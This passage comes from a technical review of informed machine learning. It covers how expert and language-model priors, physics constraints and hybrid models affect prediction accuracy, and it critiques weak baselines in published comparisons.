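With σ² = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the difference δ² − 2τ² is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the prior helps up to 50 observations. If δ is less than about 1.4 times τ, the difference is negative and the prior helps at any sample size.

The table shows the expected squared error for a prior that is off by 0.2, with three different widths.

| Observations | No prior | τ = 0.03 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 |
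|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The best width equals the prior's actual error, which is 0.2 here. If an expert is off by 0.2 and states a width of 0.2, the prior improves the estimate at every sample size. If the expert instead states a width of 0.03, the prior makes the estimate worse from 27 observations onwards, and with 200 observations the error is nearly six times as large as it would be without a prior.

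The condition assumes that the linear model is correct, the noise is normal with a known variance, the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and all coefficients share the same τ. It also compares the expert's prior only with an estimate that uses no prior, which is a weak baseline when data are scarce. Compared with a prior of the same width centred at zero, the expert's prior helps only if its centre is closer to the truth than zero is. If the true coefficient is 0.15 and the expert's centre is 0.35, the prior centred at zero will do better.

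### Asking a language model instead

Because elicitation is slow, researchers have begun to ask large language models for priors. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for priors on the risk factors for heart disease and on the ingredients that affect concrete strength. All three gave the right direction for every variable, but the widths of their priors were much worse. For heart disease, each model produced a narrower and a wider set of priors and assigned 60% or 65% confidence to the narrower one. For Claude and Gemini, the narrower set agreed less well with the data than the wider one. ChatGPT's wider set was so wide that it added almost no information.

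AutoElicit, a 2025 method by Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, automates the procedure. It rephrases the task description 100 times and each time prompts a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. It then mixes the 100 distributions into one prior. The method saved a good deal of data labelling compared with uninformative priors. It uses the language model's standard deviations without checking them against the data.

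The widths that language models give for their intervals are the weakest part of their answers. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious, and had them give an estimate and a 95% interval for each. Depending on the model and its settings, the intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (43% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5), but longer reasoning did not consistently help. On one American health survey, the median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%.

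Hobor and colleagues could correct the intervals by measuring the errors on questions with known answers and widening the other intervals to match, typically by a factor of two to five. This correction needs at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. Someone who wants a prior for an unknown coefficient seldom knows the true values of 15 similar coefficients.

Language models are also unreliable at the next step, combining a prior with evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without step-by-step reasoning did not update their probabilities accurately, and reasoning helped substantially in a game of twenty questions. A statistical program does this calculation correctly with almost no computation, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

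A prior on a coefficient suits models whose coefficients have a meaning, but the weights of a large neural network don't. In *GeoPrior-Mamba*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model score how strongly different kinds of vegetation absorb and release carbon in different climates. They gave the scores to a network that maps carbon dioxide from satellite data. Removing the scores raised the squared error by only 2%, from 0.658 to 0.671, but the network needed about 42% fewer rounds of training with the scores than without them.

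### The Zou and Liu audit

A language-model prior can look better than it is if the benchmark is well known and the model's training data included text about it, or if the prior is compared with a weak alternative. Zou and Liu designed their audit around these two problems. They took priors from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compared them with the best of several classical methods. These methods all shrink coefficients towards zero but choose the amount of shrinkage differently, and most use the data to choose it. The table shows the average prediction error (root mean squared error) over 100 random samples of 20 training cases.

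| Benchmark | Best classical method | Language-model prior | Same centre, width set from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.019 |
| California housing, partly synthetic | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 2.171 |

The prior clearly helped in New York, where it lowered the error by 5.8%, but this advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 training cases and disappeared by 100. It helped marginally on two other benchmarks and made results worse on the fourth. The large loss on the real California data comes from a few extreme test cases. The language-model prior was the most accurate on cases within the range of the training data. On a fifth benchmark, about breast cancer, Claude's prior improved the predicted probabilities and Gemini's made them worse.

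The New York data consist of 1,434 sales recorded in May and June 2026, after the language model that supplied the prior was trained. The model can't have memorised these sales, although its training data may have included information on how floor area and location affected prices in earlier years.

When Zou and Liu replaced the names of the inputs with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude returned a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, and Gemini's centres were at or near zero. The benefit therefore comes entirely from the information in the names and descriptions. In another test, they gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. The priors followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements, and these misplaced priors gave worse predictions than a weak prior did.

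The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, the two companies' models and different wordings of the prompt, so averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If 20 answers each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a program treats them as independent evidence, the combined standard deviation is 0.1/√20, or 0.022. If all 20 share an error of 0.2, the combined result is wrong by about nine of these standard deviations. A mixture such as AutoElicit's avoids this false precision because it is never narrower than a typical single answer, but its centre still has the same error.

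Much of the shared error arises because language models tend to give the overall relation between an input and the output, while a regression with several inputs needs the relation with the other inputs held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms tend to be larger and sell for more, but among houses with the same floor area, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms and may lower the price. Zou and Liu could not fix this error by rewording the prompt or by converting the numbers afterwards. A doctor's "all else being equal" poses the same difficulty, except that a facilitator can ask the doctor what "all else" includes.

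Zou and Liu then selected 18 more problems from public collections of datasets, using a rule they had fixed in advance. With 20 training cases, Gemini's priors reduced the error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four datasets were synthetic, and their descriptions did not match how the data were generated.

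Most of these results come from the smaller Gemini model, so a stronger model might do better. On these problems, which all had between four and ten named inputs, the gains were modest and the losses sometimes large, so a way to limit losses matters more than the average benefit.

### Setting the prior's weight from the data

One such means is to keep the expert's or language model's centre but ignore the stated width. The program chooses the τ that makes the observed data most probable. With uncorrelated inputs, the solution is

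τ² = (average squared gap between prior centres and data estimates) − σ²/n

or zero if this is negative. The subtracted term is the gap that noise alone would produce. With σ² = 1 and 25 observations, it is 0.04. If the average squared gap is 0.05, τ² is 0.01 and the prior gets 80% of the weight. If the gap is 0.20, τ² is 0.16 and the prior gets 20%.

Zou and Liu tested this method on a problem whose true coefficients they had drawn at random, so that any informative prior was bound to be wrong. The method cut the harm from the wrong prior to about a quarter. On an air-quality dataset, it reduced the increase in error from 17.5% to 4.3%. But it also made the gain slightly smaller where the prior was good, as the table shows for New York and the partly synthetic California data.

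They also tried an all-or-nothing rule that uses the elicited prior if its centre is closer to an estimate from the data than zero is. This rule chose the harmful air-quality prior every time, because the true coefficients there are large and even a poor guess is closer to them than zero is. A mixture of the elicited prior and a weak one, weighted by how well each fits the data, was safer. Its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best choice in hindsight, compared with 13.9% for the all-or-nothing rule.

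Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked whether priors help when a predictive model moves to a different population. They asked six language models for coefficients, 50 times each with and without reasoning, and used the spread of the answers as the prior's width instead of a stated width. They set the weight by cross-validation, which trains the predictive model on part of the data and tests each candidate weight on the rest. The table gives the best average improvement over ordinary shrinkage towards zero. Log loss measures the quality of predicted probabilities.

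| Outcome | Training population → new population | Training cases | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Newer → older housing | 284 | 7.9% (squared error) |
| Cancer deaths by county | Southern US → rest of the US | 1,106 | 2.4% (squared error) |
| Heart disease | Cleveland → Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 12.4% (log loss) |
| Diabetes | Up to age 29 → over 29 | 316 | 3.5% (log loss) |
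| Income | Private → other employment | 27,124 | None |

The diabetes figure is within the margin of error, but the ranking of patients by risk improved significantly. To test whether the content of the priors mattered, Langseth and colleagues shuffled the priors' numbers among the inputs or flipped the numbers' signs at random. The real priors performed significantly better than these corrupted versions in 20 of 24 comparisons.

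On three of the four datasets where the priors helped, they improved predictions for the original population at least as much as for the new one. They acted as better regularisation for small samples and did not specifically help the model transfer. Only the cancer data showed a benefit specific to the new population. In a single run, predictions improved by 3.9% for that population and by 0.1% for the original one.

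On the income data, cross-validation reduced the prior's influence to almost nothing, so a useless prior would have done no harm. But cross-validation tests candidates only on the training population, so it would have discarded a prior that was useful only for other populations. It also failed to pick the best prior for Boston. The candidates there ranged from 2.3% worse than no prior to 11.2% better, and the one it ranked first was 2.7% better.

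Two further facts weaken the case that the language models supplied the knowledge. All five datasets are public and most are well-known benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training. The prompts also contained hints from the researchers about the signs of the most important coefficients.

### From a description to a whole model

Someone must choose a model before an expert can put a prior on its coefficients. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) tries to remove that step too. The user describes the problem in plain words, and a language model writes many candidate statistical programs. The method runs each program on the data and averages the predictions, giving more weight to programs that made the observed data more probable.

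In one test, the user has recorded rain for 22 days and wants to predict the next. Eight days were rainy, including the last three, and the weather stayed the same from one day to the next on 17 of 21 occasions. (Domke gives 14, but the printed record has 17.) Consider just two candidate programs:

- One treats the days as independent, with an unknown chance of rain. It predicts rain with a probability of 0.375.
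- The other assumes an unknown chance that each day repeats the weather of the day before. It predicts rain with a probability of 0.783.

If each unknown chance is at first equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the second program makes the record about 28 times as probable as the first program does. Weighting the two programs equally gives a prediction of 0.58, while weighting them 1 to 28 gives 0.77. Domke's language model wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 ran. The plain average of their predictions was 0.573, and the weighted average was 0.793.

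In another test, Domke kept the data fixed at 14 heads in 20 flips and changed only the description of the coin, which was a penny straight from the US mint, one that looked standard at first glance, or one that was visibly bent. The final estimates of the coin's bias differed as those descriptions would suggest.

The method did less well on harder problems. For opinion polls and city temperatures, 55% and 72% of the programs ran, and weighting them was not obviously better than taking a plain average. For the density of gold along a rod, only 71 of 16,384 programs ran on the larger dataset, but weighting clearly improved the result. The language model was Llama 3.3, which newer models have long surpassed, so the failure rates would probably be lower today. A more lasting limitation is that one program often receives nearly all the weight. The weights compare the programs only with one another,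 so the method cannot detect a false assumption that they all share. Domke also judged most results by whether they looked sensible, without measuring accuracy over many problems.

*From Specification to Architecture* (Hevapathige and Seneviratne, 2026) proposes a "Theory Compiler" that would turn a scientific theory into a network guaranteed to obey it. The input would be a formal theory, not free text, although a language model might help to write it. A parser would split the theory into components, and a second program would translate each component into part of the network. For example, a symmetry would become an equivariant layer, and a conservation law would become a hard constraint. The output would include a proof of correctness.

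They want a compiled model to be sound, meaning that every function it can represent obeys the theory, and complete, meaning that it can represent every function that obeys it. For the shares of a mixture, the softmax is sound but not quite complete, because it never gives a share of exactly zero.

Combining rules is harder than translating them one at a time, because a part that enforces one rule can break another. For example, correcting the total of the shares can make one of them negative. Hevapathige and Seneviratne list this as an open problem, along with designing a language for theories and producing the proofs. They conjecture that compiled networks would predict at least as well as hand-designed ones with much less training data, but they have not built a compiler or tested a network. In the next one or two years, they aim to derive a known architecture automatically for a single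 field, such as classical mechanics. A working compiler would prove only that the network satisfies the theory as written, including any mistakes in it.

### Expertise or published averages

Evans and colleagues argue that priors from language models are preferable to those from human experts. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to compare two radiation schedules for brain cancer, and judged the answers quick, reasonable and in closer agreement than three doctors' would be. But they did not collect priors from doctors for comparison. Agreement between models is also poor evidence of accuracy when their errors are as strongly correlated as Zou and Liu found.

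The results Evans and colleagues report are also inconsistent with their priors. Grok's prior gave a 95% probability that the ratio of the two death rates was between 0.89 and 1.28. The data, from 28 patients, gave an estimate of about 2.8 with a very wide margin of error. Combining the two should give about 1.1, but they report 2.7. The priors probably never affected the calculation, so the study provides little evidence about whether they are any good.

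*Had Enough of Experts?* (Selby et al.) describes the language model more modestly, as an interface to the scholarly literature. Much of the audit supports this view. The centres of the language models' priors were about as useful as the true average relations in the whole population, and they reflected simple associations instead of effects with the other inputs held fixed. When Zou and Liu kept the input names but shuffled their descriptions, the priors hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, because the usual meaning of a name influenced them more than the user's description did.

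Three problems that Zou and Liu generated from textbook formulas, such as the loss of pressure in a pipe, provide the best evidence that a language model can do more than repeat published results. The prompt gave the setting and the ranges of the inputs but not the formula, and the resulting coefficients had never been published. Gemini gave the right sign for every input that mattered and exactly zero for every input that did not, but the sizes of its coefficients were inaccurate. A language model can therefore work out the direction of an effect in a new situation from general knowledge, but the evidence suggests that for the size it can at best supply published averages.

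An average may be all a modeller needs, unless the case is unusual and the people who know why have never written it down. Suppose a glacier feeds the lake in the example. Warm weeks bring more cold meltwater, so the surface warms by only 0.2 degrees for each degree the air warms. A prior centred at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is right for an ordinary lake, is then off by 0.5. By Zou and Liu's condition, with a noise variance of 1, it does harm from the fifth observation onwards. Someone who had worked on the lake could have prevented this with a sentence about the meltwater.

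Local knowledge includes which gauge freezes in January, which clinic sends only its most difficult patients, and when a rule stops applying. Setting the prior's weight from the data is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because with only a handful of measurements, an error in the prior's centre can be hard to distinguish from noise. Discussion during a structured elicitation can bring out these local facts, since experts have to explain why they disagree. A single number from a language model comes without an explanation that experts could question.

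Evans and colleagues suggest that a language model should draft the prior and a doctor should check it. This would save time, but it encourages anchoring, which they list among the faults of human experts. It seems safer for experts to write down their own judgement first and then compare it with the draft.

Some knowledge is hard to capture with either approach. An operator may recognise a failing pump by its sound without being able to describe the sound. A modeller can record the operator's verdicts and use them as training labels, but these are data by von Rueden and colleagues' definition, and they don't include the operator's reasons.

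## What a constraint costs in accuracy and when it helps

A constraint removes functions from the hypothesis set. If the constraint is true, it removes only wrong functions and leaves fewer to rule out using the data, but a false constraint also removes the right function.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of ten depths in a lake are colder than 10 °C on a summer day. Each depth is either cold or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers. Without a rule relating the depths, the researcher has to measure all ten. But in summer the water gets no warmer further down, so every depth below the first cold one is also cold. This leaves only 11 possible answers, because the cold water either starts at one of the ten depths or is absent. The researcher can then find the answer with at most four measurements by measuring near the middle of the remaining range each time.

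Now suppose a species of fish lives only at depths 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, and a model must learn where it lives. The model is given a similar rule, that a fish living at one depth also lives at every greater depth. The best answer the rule permits is that the fish lives nowhere, which is wrong at three depths. (Saying that it lives from depth 4 down would be wrong at four.) With data from all ten depths, a model without the rule is right everywhere, while the constrained model is still wrong at three.

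In the fish example, the best answer the false rule permits is the same for every depth, so the worst the rule could do was make the model ignore depth.

### The most that a shape rule can cost

In *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, Kriuk (2026) proves that this holds for shape rules in general. A shape rule limits how the output may change with an input, for example by requiring that the output never falls as the input rises. Let H be the set of functions the model can represent, C the functions in H that obey a rule about certain inputs, and A the functions in H that ignore those inputs.

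1. If a function ignores an input, its output stays the same when the input rises, so it never falls. Every function in A therefore obeys the rule, which means that A lies inside C, and C lies inside H.
2. The best function in a set is at least as good as the best function in any smaller set inside it. The lowest errors therefore satisfy error(H) ≤ error(C) ≤ error(A).
3. Subtracting error(H) gives 0 ≤ error(C) − error(H) ≤ error(A) − error(H).

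The middle quantity is how much the rule increases error. The right-hand quantity, the ablation gap, is how much error increases when the inputs are dropped altogether. The proof works for any measure of error and for a rule in either direction. It also covers rules about curvature or maximum steepness, and penalties of any weight, provided that a function that ignores the inputs incurs no penalty.

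A constraint can raise the lowest achievable error to that of a model that ignores the input. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answers are 1 and 0 respectively. An unrestricted model can make no errors. If the answer must never fall as the input rises, the model can answer 0 for both inputs, 1 for both inputs, or 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1. The first two options are wrong half the time and the third is always wrong, so the lowest error rate is ½, the same as for a model that ignores the input.

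The proof compares the best function in each set, but training rarely finds those functions. In one of Kriuk's tests, a constrained model scored 0.5625 and a model without the constrained inputs scored 0.5670, a small reversal of the order the proof requires. Training on limited data can also reverse the other inequality. With 100 or 200 patients, the constrained prostate cancer model was more accurate than the unconstrained one because the rules reduced overfitting.

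The title's "physics prior" also covers more rules than the result does. The bound fails for any rule that a function would break by ignoring its input. One example is the margin that Altendorf and colleagues added to their direction rules, because it forces the input to have an effect. Another is conservation of mass, since a model that ignores the rain can't balance the water. The bound therefore doesn't limit the harm when a mass-conserving river model receives faulty rainfall data.

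### How map coordinates made a rule look cheap

Kriuk tested the bound on 26,681 fire records from Eurasia, each matched with the weather at that time and place. The model classified each record as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire, which Kriuk treats as increasing levels of severity. Under the textbook rules, severity never falls as temperature or wind speed rises, and never rises as humidity or rain increases. Kriuk used boosted decision trees and strictly enforced a direction for each of these four inputs.

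The score was macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. They combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Here 89% of the records are wildfires, so a model that always predicts "wildfire" is right 89% of the time. Its F1 is 0.94 for wildfires but zero for the other two classes, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.31.

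The table shows the scores when Kriuk divided the records into training and test sets at random.

| Model | With map coordinates | Without map coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, no rule | 0.8316 | 0.7358 |
| Weather, with the rule | 0.7843 | 0.3888 |
| No weather | 0.7028 | 0.3132 |
| Cost of the rule | 0.0473 | 0.3470 |
| Ablation gap (most the rule could cost) | 0.1288 | 0.4226 |

The rule lowered the score about seven times as much when the model didn't have the coordinates. A fire's location carries a lot of information about climate and vegetation, and a model given only coordinates scored 0.70. A model with coordinates can do well while making little use of the weather, so even a badly wrong rule about the weather would seem to do little harm. Without coordinates, the rule removed 82% of the improvement that came from the weather inputs.

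For the figures in the table, Kriuk took the directions from the data, using each input's average effect in an unconstrained model. The textbook directions led to almost the same loss of accuracy, 0.0501 with coordinates and 0.3516 without.

Most of the large loss comes from the two rarer classes. Without coordinates, the rule reduced the F1 for controlled burns from 0.60 to zero and for uncontrolled burns from 0.65 to 0.23, while for wildfires it fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. The rules may be wrong for this task, because people choose the weather in which they start a controlled burn, and the three labels describe kinds of fire more than severity. The study is good evidence that a small loss in accuracy can be misleading, but it only weakly supports the claim that true physical rules cause a large one.

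The unconstrained model with coordinates broke the textbook rules in about 48% of tested cases, roughly what a coin flip would give. Kriuk moved one weather input slightly up and down and counted only cases where the output changed noticeably. Enforcing the rules reduced accuracy by only about 0.05, which is possible because a model can respond to an input in the wrong direction without the response affecting many of its answers. For the same reason, a modeller can't infer from a high violation rate that enforcement will greatly reduce accuracy, or from a small loss that the model had already learned the rules.

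The results also depend on how the data are split. A random split puts neighbouring fires in both the training and test sets. When Kriuk kept all fires from each 2-degree block of the map together, the unconstrained model's score fell to 0.60, the ablation gap to 0.043 and the drop in score caused by the rule to 0.018. With 10-degree blocks, the ablation gap was only 0.005, so any direction rule about the weather would have seemed to lower the score very little.

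Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. Kriuk estimated the noise from 318 pairs of models in which, in theory, one should score at least as high as the other. In 18 pairs the other model scored higher, by up to 0.022, which is more than the drop of 0.018 measured with 2-degree blocks. The true noise is probably larger, since every run used the same random seed. Kriuk advises first training two unconstrained models, one with the inputs in question and one without. If their scores differ by less than the noise, training a constrained model can't show how much the rule lowers the score.

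### How much data knowledge can replace

The bound describes the harm a rule can do with unlimited data, but most people add knowledge because they have too little data. *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage, 2023) proposes measuring the benefit by the area between two curves that plot accuracy against training set size, one for the informed model and one for the ordinary model. Dividing this area by the range of sizes gives the average gain. This measure avoids choosing one convenient size, but it gives little weight to very small datasets. If knowledge adds 20 percentage points of accuracy with 10 to 30 training examples and nothing with 30 to 300, the average gain is only 1.4 points.

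One experiment tested when knowledge helps by training a small network on an artificial problem, separating three clusters of points in a plane. The knowledge was a set of extra points near a typical example of each class. The experiment moved this knowledge and a second test set up to 3.5 units away from the training data, used six training sizes from 10 to 300, and repeated each run ten times. On test data like the training data, knowledge helped more the closer it was to the training data. On the shifted test set, it helped most when it was far from the training data and close to the test data.

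The second result follows almost directly from the experiment's design. The knowledge took the form of example points, so placing it near the shifted test set amounted to training on a few examples from there. The experiment does illustrate a sensible condition, that knowledge has to add correct information about the cases of interest that the data don't already provide. But researchers can rarely measure these distances in a real problem, because the right answers for new cases are unknown.

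Theory gives more exact answers for particular kinds of knowledge. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, study a model that learns how a system moves from one state to the next, with a penalty for breaking a known linear differential equation. They prove that with enough observations T and a suitable penalty weight, the squared error is at most

C₁ × (mismatch)^q / T^d + C₂ × noise / T

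where C₁, C₂ and q are positive constants, d is less than 1, and the mismatch measures how far the true function breaks the equation. If the equation is exactly true, the first term disappears and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Otherwise, the slower first term eventually dominates. With d = 0.8, for example, reducing that term to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data, compared with 10 times for the second term.

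Successive observations of a system are usually related, so each provides less information than an independent one would. Scampicchio and colleagues show that this dependence does not slow the final rate of learning when the model is trained with a correct equation. However, their result is an upper limit on the error and does not show how many measurements a penalty saves.

*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) shows that when an equation constrains a model, generalisation depends on the dimension of the equation's set of solutions, not on the model's number of parameters. Suppose a polynomial with ten coefficients describes the temperature along a rod. Once the temperatures have settled, the heat equation becomes ∂²u/∂x² = 0, which only straight lines satisfy. Two exact measurements then determine the whole curve, instead of ten.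 The analysis focuses on linear regression models, and extending it to neural networks remains future work.

*Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) predicts a much larger saving for machines that wear out according to a known law. It estimates that the law can cut the data a deep network needs by a factor of 10 to 100. The calculation uses the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. For a machine with 21 inputs, an exponential law with one unknown constant plus a linear function of the inputs has a pseudo-dimension of 23, while a deep network's may be in the hundreds or thousands.

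But the linear function alone has a pseudo-dimension of 22, so adding the law makes the model slightly more flexible. The whole saving comes from replacing the network with a linear function. That saving can be attributed to the physics only if the law explains enough of the wear for a linear function to model the rest, and a bound on sample size can't show whether it does.

Experiments also differ on whether knowledge helps most when data are scarcest. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) trained networks with equations that did not exactly match the process that produced the data. With ten or fewer production runs, adding the equations barely changed the error. As the number of runs grew to 60, a moderate penalty for violating the equations reduced the error by orders of magnitude compared with a network trained on data alone.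 In Jia's lake study, by contrast, pretraining on simulations helped more with 16 measurements than with thousands. The crystallization model also had to learn the parameters of its equations, and a plausible explanation is that ten runs were too few for this.

A penalty weight of 1 to 10 worked well, but a weight of 1,000 made the predictions worse because fitting the equations then interfered with fitting the measurements. Even with that weight, the network was more accurate than the equations solved alone with their reference parameters. An expert's prior that is wrong and too narrow does similar harm once there are enough observations.

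### Predictions outside the training data

In their 2026 summary, Karpatne and colleagues write that scientific principles allow a model to extrapolate because they hold in situations that the training data don't cover. This is reasonable, but even when a principle holds everywhere, the learned part of the model can still determine most of the answer. Results from recent controlled tests differ on how much adding such principles helps.

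*Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test in favour of constraints. It trained three kinds of model on data from 918 river basins in Central Europe for 1960–1990 and tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023. The hybrid used a neural network to set the parameters of HBV, a traditional water model. The scores are median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies.

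| Model | Score | Change from the cold to the warm period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV alone | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

The LSTM remained more accurate than the hybrid even in the warmer years, but the hybrid lost less accuracy, which is what "generalize better" in the title refers to. For studies of climate change, the size of the predicted change may matter more. Observed average flow was 4.6% to 9.4% lower in the later period, while the LSTM predicted a fall of 8.5% to 12.6%. The hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed changes. In basins dominated by snow, all three models lost similar amounts of accuracy, which suggests that HBV's simple treatment of snow did little to help the hybrid there.

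The 2025 study of extreme floods by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues gives less support. They trained the models on 531 basins in the United States, using only years in which a river stayed below the level it exceeds about once in five years, and tested them on the years with larger floods. Over the whole test period, the median score was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. For floods rarer than once in 25 years, the errors of the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than the errors of the same model run from different random starting points.

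The hybrid does predict the very highest peaks better, but partly because of how the test was set up. The LSTM couldn't predict more than 83.9 mm of flow per day, and seven of the ten worst basins in one group in the Pacific Northwest had floods above that limit. Training on all years would probably raise it. The hybrid also underestimated many peaks, because the physics meant to help it extrapolate was too simple for the most extreme cases. Its water model sends all water through slowly draining stores, so it can't reproduce a sudden rush of water over the surface.

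Results for learned equation solvers are equally mixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (2026) reports an error of 0.0046 for its physics-based solver on problems outside the training distribution, while versions that learned from data had errors of 0.31 to 0.39. *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* (2025), however, tested networks trained to turn an input function, such as the heat supplied along a rod, into the solution of an equation. Adding a physics penalty did not solve the problem of generalizing to classes of input function that differed from those used in training.

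Suppose all the training inputs are combinations of sin x, sin 2x and sin 3x. A new combination of these three waves lies in the same subspace as the training data, but an input containing sin 4x does not. The networks' errors rose sharply for inputs outside the training subspace, even when the loss included the equation. This is probably because training applies the penalty only to the training inputs, so nothing pushes the network to satisfy the equation for sin 4x. A rule built into the architecture isn't limited to the training inputs, which may be why the equivariant network in *Certified World Models* kept nearly the same accuracy in orientations absent from its training data.

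A good result on shifted data also doesn't prove that physics was responsible. *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) trained models of an electricity grid on data from one kind of simulation and tested them on data from another. The physics-informed network handled the change best, but XGBoost, which used no physics, was only slightly worse.

### Weak baselines and missing failures

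All these results depend on which comparisons researchers choose and which results they publish. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) provide the best audit of this problem in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They looked for every article that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a conventional numerical method in solving a fluid-related equation. They found 82 such articles up to April 2023, and 76 claimed that the learned solver was better.

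They asked whether each of the 76 comparisons followed two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a conventional solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01%, and a network takes one second to reach 1%. The network seems 100 times faster, but the conventional solver might also reach 1% in one second on a coarser grid. The second rule is to use a conventional method that is efficient for the equation in question. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, and the articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

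McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger conventional methods. The conventional method beat the learned one in seven of them. One learned solver went from 24 times faster than the conventional method to 10 times slower, and another went from 12 times faster to between 35 and 500 times slower. A third was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of 1,000.

Failures also seem to go unreported. In a random sample of articles, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, of which 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles that claimed an advantage with 60 randomly chosen articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than conventional solvers for such problems. In the first group, 80% of abstracts compared speed or the amount of computation with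 that of a conventional method, but only 8% did in the second.

McGreivy and Hakim's audit of baselines is stronger than their evidence about reporting. Some articles on physics-informed networks may have left out speed because they were written for another purpose, and McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of bias but no proof. Their main review also excludes physics-informed networks, weather models and problems of inferring unknown parameters, so the 79% figure can't be applied to informed machine learning as a whole.

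The two rules are also useful outside fluids. HardNet, for instance, was much faster than a conventional solver but gave slightly worse answers, so that test does not show how their speeds compare at equal accuracy. Most studies of informed learning compare a network that has the knowledge with one that lacks it. This shows whether the knowledge helps the network, but users also need to know whether the network improves on a well-tuned conventional method that uses the same knowledge.

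Karpatne and colleagues call for standard datasets and evaluation procedures to measure progress on out-of-distribution prediction and interpretability. Shared tests would make it harder for researchers to choose a convenient data split or a weak model to compare against. *HydroTuring* (2026), an early example for water models, feeds a model artificial weather and checks whether the response is physically possible.

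One of the models it tested was a publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting. The model passed several checks. For example, its runoff stayed within the limits set by the rain and was higher in a wetter basin. But when the test used storms up to ten times as large as the largest in the record, only 35 of the 526 mm of added rain ran off, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm. An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal this fault, because the record contains no such storm. Another 26 checks could not be scored, 24 of them because they need quantities the model doesn't output, such as evaporation or stored water. A benchmark that only counted failures would therefore favour models that output fewer quantities.
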